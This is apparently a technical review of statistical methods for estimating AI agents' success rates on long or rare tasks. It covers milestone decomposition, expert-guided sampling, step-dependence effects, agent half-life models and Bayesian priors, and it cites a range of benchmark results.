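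Agents can also skip a milestone or guess its answer. One of the ten tasks had a part with 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier part could still guess correctly one time in 12. Guessing matters most when the agent rarely succeeds without it. If an agent solves the earlier part once in 1,000 runs and otherwise guesses, it gives the right answer in 8.4% of runs, but the milestone estimate would be at most 0.1%. An evaluator may not want to count a lucky guess in a puzzle, but in a cyberattack a correctly guessed password works as well as one the agent found by searching.

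Sometimes the agent uses a method that the evaluator did not foresee. On the marathon task, the researchers expected speeds in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The difficulty is greater in open-ended tasks. In the team's example, an agent building a website for playing chess on a hexagonal board could use many different web frameworks and ways of representing the game. A golden solution for the later milestones would settle these choices in advance. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define any milestones for a task in which the agent builds a computer worm, because the right steps depend on how the language model that the worm queries behaves.

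A newer model also achieved many of its successes outside the expected path. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs for scientific imaging, compares complete solutions with separate checks of the agent's plan and of the functions in its code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed five of the seven tasks on which both the plan and the functions were correct, and three of the 22 on which both were wrong. The published percentages imply that it completed 17 tasks, so an evaluator who required both checks would have missed the 12 successes with at least one failed check. In some cases the agent recovered by revising its work, and in one it used the wrong algorithm but still produced an image within the permitted error. These checks are not milestones in a fixed order, so the figures do not directly measure the bias of the milestone method.

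The agent may also make progress that the grader doesn't detect. In the ten-task experiment, agents sometimes forgot to submit an intermediate answer or used the wrong format. A model could guess the output of a long program without running it, or do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Better grading can fix formatting errors, but a fixed list of milestones still can't cover a method that nobody anticipated.

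We can write the size of the bias as a simple equation. If c is the share of successful runs that pass every milestone in order, then

idealised success rate = c × outcome-based success rate

In this experiment c was 79% over all successful runs, ranging from one in three on the agent script task to 100% on the doubling task. An evaluator who knew c could divide the milestone estimate by it, but estimating c requires a good number of successful complete runs, and an evaluator who had those would not need the milestone method.

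Long tasks may have a much smaller c. Suppose a successful agent has a 10% chance of getting past each milestone in a way that earns no credit. With two milestones, 81% of successes earn credit for both. With 32, as in AISI's simulated network attack, only 3% earn credit for all of them, and the true success rate is about 29 times the estimate. But c also depends on whether the task can be done in other ways. The doubling task had the most milestones in the experiment, but its instructions left no other way to do it.

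The researchers think that milestones suit a narrow range of tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has no obvious way to change the order of the steps. They expect the milestone method to be more precise than complete runs on such a task, though they did not test this. Even on this task, an agent can avoid downloading wallet software by writing a short program that generates a key and an address. An evaluator should look for such shortcuts before relying on the bound.

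### How the expert methods did

Both expert methods let the agent take any route that the expert recognises as progress, so the column of outcome-based success rates is the more relevant comparison for both. Højmark and colleagues compared their expert best-of-N estimates with these rates, and counted an expert best-of-N run as finished when it submitted the right final answer.

Expert best-of-N was too low on all ten tasks and did worse than guessing 50% for every task. It estimated a 0.4% chance of success on the doubling task, but the agent completed 96% of its runs of that task. The estimate matches 1/256, which the method gives when the expert takes the first continuation at each of eight steps. If that happened, the agent needed no help, and the whole error came from the factor of 1/2 at every step.

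The method also failed to rank the tasks correctly. Its estimate for the agent script task, which the agent almost never completed, was twice its estimate for the doubling task. Over the ten tasks, the correlation with the outcome-based success rate was 0.21 for expert best-of-N, 0.75 for the Expert Completion Ratio and 0.91 for milestones. The best-of-N estimates were this low even without the failed runs.

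The Expert Completion Ratio was much better, but it came closer than the milestone estimate on only two of the ten tasks, the agent script and Secret Santa. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Expert Completion Ratio because the team had chosen tasks that suit milestones and used at least 200 tests for each milestone estimate, but only three runs with ten samples per step for the ratio. In the earlier six-step example, a single run had a standard deviation of 13 points, and averaging three such runs would reduce it to about 8. An estimate of 37% for the Fibonacci task, where the measured rate was 29%, is therefore unsurprising.

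In the freon task, the agent had to calculate quantities of freon, a refrigerant, under various conditions. The Expert Completion Ratio was 24%, but the agent passed every milestone in 58% of its runs and gave the right final answer in 91%. This task accounts for about a third of the method's total error measured against outcome-based grading.

The researchers do not explain the result, but recovery from mistakes is one possible reason. If the task took six messages, an estimate of 24% means that about 79% of the continuations were useful at each step. To succeed in 91% of its runs, the agent would have had to recover from about 93% of the messages that were not useful. At the 55% recovery rate that Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks, it would have succeeded in only about 55% of its runs. Other numbers of steps give similar figures, so recovery probably explains only part of the gap.

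A strict expert or an unfinished run, which counts as zero, could explain some of the remaining gap. If one of the three runs did not finish, the other two averaged 36%. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations from the published average, so evaluators who use the method should report the count at each step and the result of each run.

### How far the results carry over

These methods are mainly useful for estimating success rates too low to measure directly, and the experiment hardly tested that. The lowest rate was one success in 100 runs, on the agent script task under idealised grading, and the next lowest was 20%. The team chose easier tasks because measuring a low rate accurately takes so many complete runs. The results therefore show how the methods perform when an evaluator could measure the success rate directly. Most tasks also had only two or three milestones, so small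 errors at each milestone had little chance to compound.

The expert results are harder to generalise than the milestone results. The researchers mention no outside experts, so they probably judged the messages themselves, on tasks they had designed and knew the answers to. They also do not report whether the judges already knew the measured success rates. An expert judging an agent's progress on an unsolved problem would find it harder to tell which messages are useful.

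GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now far behind the strongest models, so the size of the errors may have changed. Højmark's team expected milestones to become less useful as evaluations grow more complex, because predefined steps will cover fewer of the possible solutions. A more capable agent may also find more routes that the evaluator did not think of, which would worsen the underestimation.

Milestone estimates could also be too high if they use success rates measured from clean starting states. Peng and colleagues cite results from SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 programming milestones in seven code repositories. Agents scored about 80% or higher when each milestone started from a clean, correct version of the code, but the best score was 38% when they had to keep building on their own work. Peng and colleagues point out that these are average scores, not a product of success rates for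 a whole task. Højmark and colleagues mostly avoided this overestimation by starting later milestones from the agent's own earlier work, so the underestimation they found does not show what would happen with golden solutions.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the ten-task experiment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues still cite it as evidence that milestone estimates can be too low, but they report no new comparison of estimates with complete runs. Their own bounds apply only if the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route.

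One possible remedy is weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues suggested for future work. The evaluator starts many runs at once, gives them equal weights that add up to 1, and pauses them at set times. At each pause, the evaluator groups the runs by how promising they look, then copies runs in the promising groups and drops some in the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the runs that succeed.

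Unlike the milestone method, this method does not count a run as a failure for missing an intermediate result. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* proves that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the runs. Poor groups only make it less precise. A run that takes an unexpected route might be placed in an unpromising group and receive few copies, but on average its success would still count in full. However, the experiments in that paper concern single responses, such as toxic stories. Applying the method to agents would require saving and copying the complete state of each run, including any files and servers the agent has changed.

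## What if success at one step depends on what came before?

The chain rule gives the exact end-to-end success rate only if the evaluator tests each step from the states the agent would reach on its own, in the same proportions. These states include the agent's plan, its earlier messages, the files it has written and the number of tokens it has left. If any of these affects later steps, a test that starts from a different state can measure the wrong rate.

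### Good runs and bad runs

Suppose a task has 20 steps. In half of its runs, the agent starts with a good plan and passes each step with probability 0.99. In the other half, it starts with a poor plan and passes each step with probability 0.80. The average rate is 0.895, so treating the steps as independent gives an estimate of 0.895²⁰, or 11%. But runs with a good plan finish 82% of the time and runs with a poor plan finish 1% of the time, so the true success rate is 41%.

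The 11% estimate is too low because it doesn't account for how the mix of runs changes from step to step. Runs with a poor plan fail early, so most runs that reach the later steps have a good plan.

| Step | Share of remaining runs with a good plan | Success rate among remaining runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 55% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 87% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 98% | 98.7% |

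Multiplying the success rates of all 20 steps, each measured among the remaining runs, gives the correct 41%. The error from using 0.895 for every step grows quickly with the length of the task. With five steps, the estimate would be 57% and the true rate 64%. With 100 steps, the estimate would be about 1 in 66,000 and the true rate 18%. Lasting differences between runs always push the true rate above the estimate, because for a task of k steps, the average of the runs' k-th powers is never less than the k-th power of their average rate.

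Differences between steps have the opposite effect. If every run passes ten of the steps with probability 0.99 and the other ten with probability 0.80, the average rate is again 0.895, but the agent finishes only 9.7% of its runs. This matters if the evaluator tests only some of the steps and assumes the rest have the same average rate, but not if the evaluator measures every step separately.

In the example with two plans, resampled starting states give the right answer if the saved state contains the plan. Tests of the tenth step then start from runs that passed the first nine. Of these runs, 87% have a good plan, and the measured success rate is the correct 96.6%.

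A golden solution replaces the mixture with a single state. If that state includes a good plan, the measured success rate is 0.99 at every step after the first, and the estimate for the whole task is 0.895 × 0.99¹⁹, or 74%. If it includes no plan and the agent makes a new one in each test, the measured rate is 0.895 at every step and the estimate is 11%. The true rate is 41% in both cases, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the test results.

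Resampling also fails if the evaluator doesn't save whatever makes a run good or bad. Suppose both plans work equally well, but a simulated network configures its servers differently each time it starts, and the agent does well on only half of the configurations. If the evaluator restores the agent's messages but restarts the network, each test gets a new configuration and the estimate falls back to 11%.

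The Expert Completion Ratio multiplies the rates within each run before averaging over runs, so it preserves the difference between good and bad runs as long as the expert does not turn a bad run into a good one. But with only three runs, there is a one in four chance that all of them have the same kind of plan, and the estimate would then be about 82% if the plans are good or 1% if they are bad. If the evaluator instead averaged the counts at each step over many runs and then multiplied, the estimate would again be 11%.

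### Does the error rate stay the same over a long task?

The best evidence for a constant error rate comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

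For every move, the system made new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system counted the answers as votes for the next move until one answer led every other by three votes.

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on single moves from puzzles of different sizes, always starting from a correct position. Each model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The design removes almost everything that could make one step depend on another. Each call needs only the position on the pegs and the previous move, so a state prepared by the evaluator is identical to one the system would reach by itself.

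Most agents keep a growing history, so this result does not apply to them. In earlier work that Meyerson and colleagues cite, models had to write out the whole solution at once. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move would give a 77% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks. The models and prompts differed between the two experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

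Even with a new call for every move, some moves were harder than others. If every move had an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first two votes would both be wrong at only about one move in the puzzle. Both votes were wrong much more often when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers. One move needed 18 rounds of voting even after they excluded such answers.

A test on a random sample can miss a small number of hard moves. GPT-4.1 mini had answered the same 10,000 random moves twice before the full run, and no move was wrong both times. But if 50 of the million moves are hard, a sample of 10,000 includes none of them 62% of the time. Even one hard move can limit the success rate of the whole run, however low the average error rate is. If the model gets a move right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the correct answer wins the vote with probability 0.6³/(0.6³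 + 0.4³), or 77%, so the system cannot solve the puzzle more often than that.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that did keep their history. Each model had a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If a model had a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of a run without mistakes would take 69 turns to fall below half. Part of the drop in accuracy after the first turn may occur because the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition.

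To find out whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Some very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse when it contained errors. Prompting models to check their earlier totals did not fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped a good deal, which fits the stable error rates in the Hanoi experiment.

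The product of step success rates can still be correct despite this effect. In the adding task, one wrong total fails the run, so any run that can still succeed has made no errors so far. The run's success rate is therefore the product of each step's accuracy when all earlier steps were correct, and testing from golden starting states would measure those accuracies properly.

What came before a step matters when an agent can make mistakes and still pass a milestone. By the time an agent has written a working program, its history may contain failed commands, wrong guesses and abandoned code. Resampled starting states keep these missteps, which a golden solution leaves out.

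Agents that reason before they act may be less sensitive to their earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, the models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The history they were given left out their earlier reasoning, and the researchers suggest this may be one reason for the result. An agent that keeps its earlier reasoning might behave differently.

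The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The same researchers read notes on failed runs from three benchmarks and found that agents had repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, where agents shop online, and 48% on ALFWorld, which has text-based household tasks. But reading failed runs cannot show whether the agents would have succeeded if their history had contained no mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

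### Do agents have a half-life?

If agents failed at a constant rate in some unit of task length, evaluators could predict their success on long tasks from their success on short ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed using the time a human needs for the task. He examined METR's results on 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is

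success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 1 in 16 four-hour tasks.

The model also predicts that the task length for an 80% success rate is about a third of the half-life. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. The model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% rate, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. His explanation was that long tasks have many parts and failing any part fails the whole task. The milestone method makes the same assumption.

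Human success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would therefore predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but the measured rate was still above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average might combine people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant rate. New fits to the data had used a curve with an additional number k, the shape:

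success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. The fits gave values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, which suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these fits cannot support that conclusion. METR runs each task at only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with other, longer tasks rather than following an agent through a single task. Some tasks are also harder per minute than others, which can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote.

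Suppose the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its failure rate never changes within a task.

| Task length | Average success rate | Prediction from the half-hour tasks with one half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.6% |

The average falls more slowly than a single half-life predicts, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. The same happened in the example with good and poor plans, where the success rate among remaining runs rose from 89.5% to 98.7% although no individual run improved.

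Running the same task more than once can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at an equally demanding task twice as long, because squaring 2^(−t/h) gives 2^(−2t/h). So if short and long tasks have the same mixture of difficulty, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the average success rate on two-hour tasks (both are 45% in the example). The chance of two successes should be lower than the two-hour success rate if the failure rate falls within each task, and higher if it rises.

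Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data and found no significant evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. In the older set, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to rising failure rates. In the newer set, so did the results for three of the five strong models with suitable data. For these results, Zhao compared runs that METR launched at different times, because runs launched together may fail for a shared reason.

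The evidence for rising failure rates is much weaker than the argument against falling ones. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set for which METR had timed people doing the work, none of the ten strongest models showed a significant rise. The test also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data cannot confirm. A shape above 1 might only mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for humans. Zhao suggests settling the question by running the same task repeatedly and stopping it at several lengths.

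The shape matters a lot when an evaluator extrapolates from the beginning of a task to the end. Suppose an agent gets through the first five hours of a 20-hour task half the time. With a constant failure rate, it completes the whole task 6% of the time. If k is 0.75, it completes the task 14% of the time. If k is 2, which is close to Zhao's median estimate for the strongest models in the newer data, it completes the task about once in 65,000 runs. An evaluator can avoid choosing between these assumptions by measuring success on the later parts directly, starting from states the agent reached itself.

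### Failing a step or never reaching it

In the security task from *Beyond End-to-End Success*, the agent had to find a value, complete eight other actions and then use the value. The researchers created 92 versions of the task and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on each version three times, once without help, once with a hint about which services used which protocol, and once with a neutral message of the same length. They later repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

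| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, neutral message | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Found the value, hint | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
| Finished the task, neutral message | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |
| Finished after finding the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

The older model had trouble finding the value but almost always finished once it had it, whereas the newer model nearly always found the value and then usually failed. An evaluator who remeasured only the step of finding the value, and kept the older model's 98% for the rest of the task, would have predicted that the newer model would finish 97% of its runs with the neutral message, but it finished 44%. The study does not identify why the newer model failed after finding the value, but it shows that evaluators need to remeasure every factor for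 each new model.

In the experiment, the hint made no visible difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's success after it had found the value. From that point, it finished 63 of 65 runs without any message and 86 of 88 with the hint. For this model and task, an evaluator could therefore have used the hint to produce starting states and still measured the later success rate correctly. The study does not give the same breakdown for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

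Sometimes no run reaches the step an evaluator wants to study. In another task, the researchers wanted to see what agents do when an action has an unclear result twice in a row. None of the 20 runs got that far, because the agents generally switched approaches after the first unclear result. An evaluator could place the agent in that situation artificially, but the result would have little bearing on the end-to-end success rate if the agent rarely gets there by itself.

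In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) record the first invalid action in each run, to separate whether a run reaches a point from whether it fails there. An action is invalid if the environment cannot carry it out, for example because it refers to a record that does not exist. For each number of actions k, they calculate the share of all runs that made at least k actions with the first k all valid. This equals the share of runs that made at least k actions, multiplied by the share of those runs whose first k actions were all valid.

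If 60 of 100 runs make at least ten actions, and the first ten are all valid in 45 of them, those 45 are 45% of all runs but 75% of the runs that reached ten actions. The other 40 runs ended before the tenth action, and some of them may have ended early because the agent had already finished the task. Counting all 40 as failures would make the agent look much less reliable than it was.

An invalid action does not always make the run fail, either. In one test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick worked from a plan it had written in advance. It took at least one invalid action in 190 of 200 runs, but 138 of those runs still succeeded, as did all 10 of the others. Counting every run with an invalid action as a failure would have given a success rate of 5%, while the actual rate was 74%. Without a plan, the same model succeeded in only about 1% of the 126 runs with an invalid action. Whether a mistake makes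 the run fail can therefore depend on how the developer sets up the agent, as well as on the model and the task.

Rezaeian and colleagues ran each of the 200 tasks once with each set-up. Their curves therefore combine easy and hard tasks, as METR's do, and cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to take an invalid action as a single task goes on.

### What an average of 16 milestones implies

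When an agent rarely finishes a task, evaluators often report how far it gets on average. In AISI's simulated network attack, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 passed an average of 16 of the 32 milestones but finished none of its ten runs.

We can turn the average into a completion rate if we assume that Opus 4.6 had the same success rate q at every milestone and that each run ended at its first failure. The chance of passing at least i milestones is then qⁱ, so the average number passed is

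q + q² + … + q³²

This equals 16 when q is about 0.953. At that rate, the agent would finish q³² of its runs, or about 22%. It would fail ten runs in a row 9% of the time, so AISI's result does not rule this out. Under the same assumption, finishing 3 runs in 10, as Mythos Preview did, requires a rate of about 0.963 per milestone, only one percentage point higher.

But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. All of the following patterns give an average of 16 milestones:

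| Pattern | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Every run passes 16 milestones and fails the next one | 0% |
| 98% at each of the first 16 milestones, 77.6% at each of the others | 1.3% |
| 95.3% at every milestone | 22% |
| 94.1% at each of the first 16 milestones, 100% at the others | 38% |
| Half of the runs fail at the first milestone and half finish | 50% |

If the hard milestones come late, many runs get halfway but few finish. If they come early, many runs fail quickly, but the rest are likely to finish. The completion rate cannot exceed 50%, because each finished run contributes 32 milestones to the average.

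Differences between runs can also change the completion rate without changing the average number of milestones passed. Suppose an agent passes each milestone with probability 0.99 in 45% of its runs and 0.84 in the rest. It still passes about 15 or 16 milestones on average, but it finishes 33% of its runs instead of 22%.

To estimate the completion rate, a reader would need to know how many runs reached each milestone, how many passed it and how many ran out of tokens there. The published average for Opus 4.6 is compatible with all ten runs stopping between the 15th and 18th milestones, and also with runs stopping at widely scattered points. In the first case, the reader would know that this part was hard but would have no information about the last 14 milestones. In the second, a constant rate would be more plausible.

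## Where can a better prior come from?

An evaluator who uses a uniform, Jeffreys or 1/50 prior fixes α and β before seeing any results. Evaluators can instead learn α and β from results on many steps or tasks. An agent that has done well on most of the steps tested so far will probably do well on the next one too, and a learned prior can reflect this.

### Fitting one prior to many steps

Statisticians call the simplest method empirical Bayes. It treats the steps' success rates as draws from a single Beta distribution and finds the α and β that best explain the counts. If a step's rate comes from Beta(α, β), the probability of s successes in n tests is

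P(s) = C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to arrange s successes among n tests, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to 1. The formula is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the steps and searches for the α and β that maximize the product.

A rougher method needs only the mean and variance of the observed rates. These rates vary partly because some steps are harder than others and partly because each step has few tests. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources in their framework for agents:

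variance of observed rates = τ² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n

where τ² is the variance of the true rates pᵢ. For a Beta distribution with mean m, τ² = m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), so the mean and τ² together determine α and β.

Suppose an expert judges ten samples at each of ten steps and finds 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 4 useful ones. The observed rates have a mean of 80% and a variance of 0.04. If every step had a true rate of 80%, sampling noise would produce a variance of only 0.016, so the true rates probably differ between steps. Solving the two equations gives τ² = 0.027 and α + β = 5. The fitted prior is Beta(4, 1), which is equivalent to five earlier tests with four successes. The beta-binomial search gives a similar result, about Beta(4.4, 1.1).

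A step with 10 useful samples out of 10 now has the posterior Beta(14, 1), with a mean of 14/15, or 93%. The prior counts as five tests and the data as ten, so the estimate moves a third of the way from 100% to the group's 80%. For the step with 4 out of 10, the estimate rises from 40% to 53%, also a third of the way to 80%. If the prior had the same mean but α + β = 50, the estimate for the first step would fall to 83%.

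| Prior on each step | Step with 10 of 10 | Step with 4 of 10 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw fractions) | 100% | 40% | 7.6% |
| α = β = 1/50 | 99.8% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Jeffreys | 95% | 41% | 5.6% |
| Uniform | 92% | 42% | 4.3% |
| Fitted, Beta(4, 1) | 93% | 53% | 9.3% |

The uniform and fitted priors give similar estimates for the step with a 100% success rate, but the fitted prior's estimate for the whole task is more than twice as high. The uniform prior pulls every rate towards 50%, which lowers nine of the ten. The fitted prior pulls them towards 80%, so it lowers the rates above 80% and raises those below it. Because the rates are multiplied together, raising one from 40% to 53% changes the task estimate more than lowering another from 100% to 93%.

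Empirical Bayes fails if the agent succeeds in every sample at every step. The counts then become more probable as β shrinks towards zero, so the fitted prior puts all its probability on the agent never failing. To avoid this, the evaluator has to include results from other tasks on which the agent made some mistakes.

### When α and β are uncertain too

Ten steps give little information about how strongly to pull each step's estimate toward the average. In the example, the observed counts are only 2.6 times as probable under the best-fitting prior as under one with the same 80% mean and α + β = 2, and only 2.4 times as probable as under one with α + β = 20. The prior with α + β = 2 would put the perfect step's success rate at 97% and the whole task's at 8.6%, while the one with α + β = 20 would put them at 87% and 10.4%. Empirical Bayes picks one value of α + β and ignores this uncertainty,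 so its intervals are too narrow.

A hierarchical model puts a distribution on α and β as well. An evaluator might fix the mean at 80% and start with 2, 5 and 20 as equally likely values of α + β. The ten counts change their probabilities to 21%, 56% and 23%. Averaging the three estimates with these weights gives 92.5% for the perfect step, and the interval around it reflects how much the three estimates differ. A full model uses a continuous range of values for α + β and also lets the mean vary.

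A hierarchical model also gives less pessimistic estimates than independent uniform priors, because success at one step raises the estimates for the others. In the extreme case, all ten steps have the same unknown success rate x, and a uniform prior on x implies a mean of 1/11 for the task, the average of x¹⁰. If all ten samples succeed at every step, the posterior for x is Beta(101, 1) and the estimate for the task is 101/111, or 91%. Independent uniform priors would give 42%. Real steps are related but not identical, and in a hierarchical model the data determine how much the estimates for different steps influence each other, which statisticians call partial pooling.

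*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that AISI built for models of this kind. The software models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects, such as one for the agent, one for the kind of task and one for the individual task. The paper recommends it for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and gives a rule of thumb of at least 20 to 30 data points per group for conventional tests.

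### A shared prior for 57 mathematics problems

The clearest recent test of a fitted Beta prior used mathematical reasoning problems rather than practical agent tasks. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) gave each of four models 24 short attempts at each of 57 olympiad-level problems, with 200,000 tokens per attempt. They used the results to predict how many of 171 longer trials (three per problem) would succeed.

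For each model, they fitted one Beta(a, b) prior to the counts from all 57 problems, using the beta-binomial method. If u of m short attempts succeeded, the chance of at least one success in K more is

1 − ∏ (b + m − u + j)/(a + b + m + j), with j running from 0 to K − 1

With a uniform prior and no successes in 24 attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight more attempts is 1 − 25/33, or 24%. Using the observed success rate of 0/24 instead would give zero.

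The fitted prior made almost no difference. The typical error over the four models fell from 5.94 to 5.92 successes out of 171 for single long attempts, and from 5.84 to 5.73 for pairs of attempts. With 24 tests per problem, the data probably outweighed the prior. The score is also a sum over all the problems, so lowering high estimates and raising low ones has little effect on the total.

A second estimator, which did better, treats a solution as two milestones, finding a strategy and turning it into a proof. To measure the second milestone, the researchers gave the model a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words, which works like a golden starting state. They did this only three times per problem. They put a Beta prior on finding the strategy. For how long the proof takes, they used a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes.

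| Method | Error, single attempts | Error, pairs of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempts, no prior | 5.94 | 5.84 |
| Short attempts, fitted Beta prior | 5.92 | 5.73 |
| Two milestones, no priors | 4.57 | 5.11 |
| Two milestones, fitted priors | 4.36 | 3.76 |

The priors helped more here, probably because three runs per problem are too few to give a reliable estimate on their own. But for single attempts by GPT-5.5, adding the priors raised the error of the two-milestone method from 3.04 to 3.66.

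The calculation also handles failures whose cause is unknown. When a short attempt fails, nobody knows whether the model lacked a strategy or ran out of tokens while writing the proof. Hasan and colleagues average over every possible division of the failures between these two causes, weighting each division by its probability given the data. Evaluators of agents have the same problem with failed complete runs that lack checkpoints, and could treat them in the same way.

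### How many tasks stand behind the prior

Milletarì and Kundu deal with agents, namely tool-using agents for business tasks. They do not fit a Beta distribution and need only the mean and variance of the success rates. Their formula for the variance of an average over M tasks with N runs each is

(τ² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N) / M

More runs per task shrink only the second term. In a simulated example, 20 tasks have 20 runs each and the average success rate is 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the formula gives 7.3. The larger figure applies to predicting performance on new tasks. For the same 20 tasks, the remaining uncertainty is only about 2 points.

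When an evaluator uses α and β from other tasks to predict success on a new one, the number of those tasks matters most. Thousands of runs over five tasks still provide only five success rates from which to estimate the prior.

### Predicting the prior from a partial solution

A fitted prior is the same for every step in its group. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained models to predict a separate Beta distribution at each step. Their work is also on mathematical reasoning, but with problems that include images. The model, BetaPRM, takes a problem and a partial solution and outputs the expected chance μ of reaching the right answer and the concentration κ. The distribution's parameters are then α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ.

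For each partial solution, the training data contain 16 sampled continuations and the number of them that reached the right answer. The main part of the training loss is the negative logarithm of the beta-binomial probability of that number. This term penalises misplaced confidence. If BetaPRM predicts a 90% chance and 8 of the 16 continuations succeed, the probability of that result is 1.2% with κ = 5 but 0.02% with κ = 100. An ordinary model trained on the fraction 8/16 would not learn how far to trust its prediction.

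The researchers used BetaPRM to choose among 16 candidate solutions, marking down those with many uncertain steps. Compared with an ordinary scoring model, it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model, and detected wrong steps about as well. In another test, they stopped generating solutions once one was reliably ahead and otherwise continued from uncertain points. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and slightly increased accuracy.

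BetaPRM's better choices between solutions do not prove that its 95% intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time. Its training data also contain few hard steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 86% of continuations in this data set succeed, and only 3.6% of steps have no success in 16 continuations. Such data give a model few examples of the rare successes that matter in evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

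BetaPRM estimates the chance of finishing correctly from a given point, so each prediction already accounts for all later steps. An evaluator who trained a similar model for agents would therefore not multiply its predictions together, as they would with step success rates. For example, if three steps remain and each has an 80% success rate, the correct predictions before the first, second and third steps are 51%, 64% and 80%. The chance of completing the task is the first prediction, 51%, while multiplying all three would wrongly give 26%.

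### How often small-sample intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, for 3, 10, 30 and 100 test questions. They drew 100 true rates and simulated 200 data sets of each size for every rate. Credible intervals from a uniform prior and Wilson intervals, a frequentist method for proportions, had about the right coverage at every size. Coverage was too low for the usual error bars and for bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results. Even *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which adopts a frequentist framework, counts one of its own recommended intervals as evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

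The uniform prior was bound to do well here, because the simulation drew the true rates from it. Matching the prior to the simulation guarantees the right coverage only on average over all rates, and coverage at a particular rate can be very different. The table shows the exact coverage of 95% intervals with a uniform prior and ten tests.

| True success rate | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
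| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 90% |
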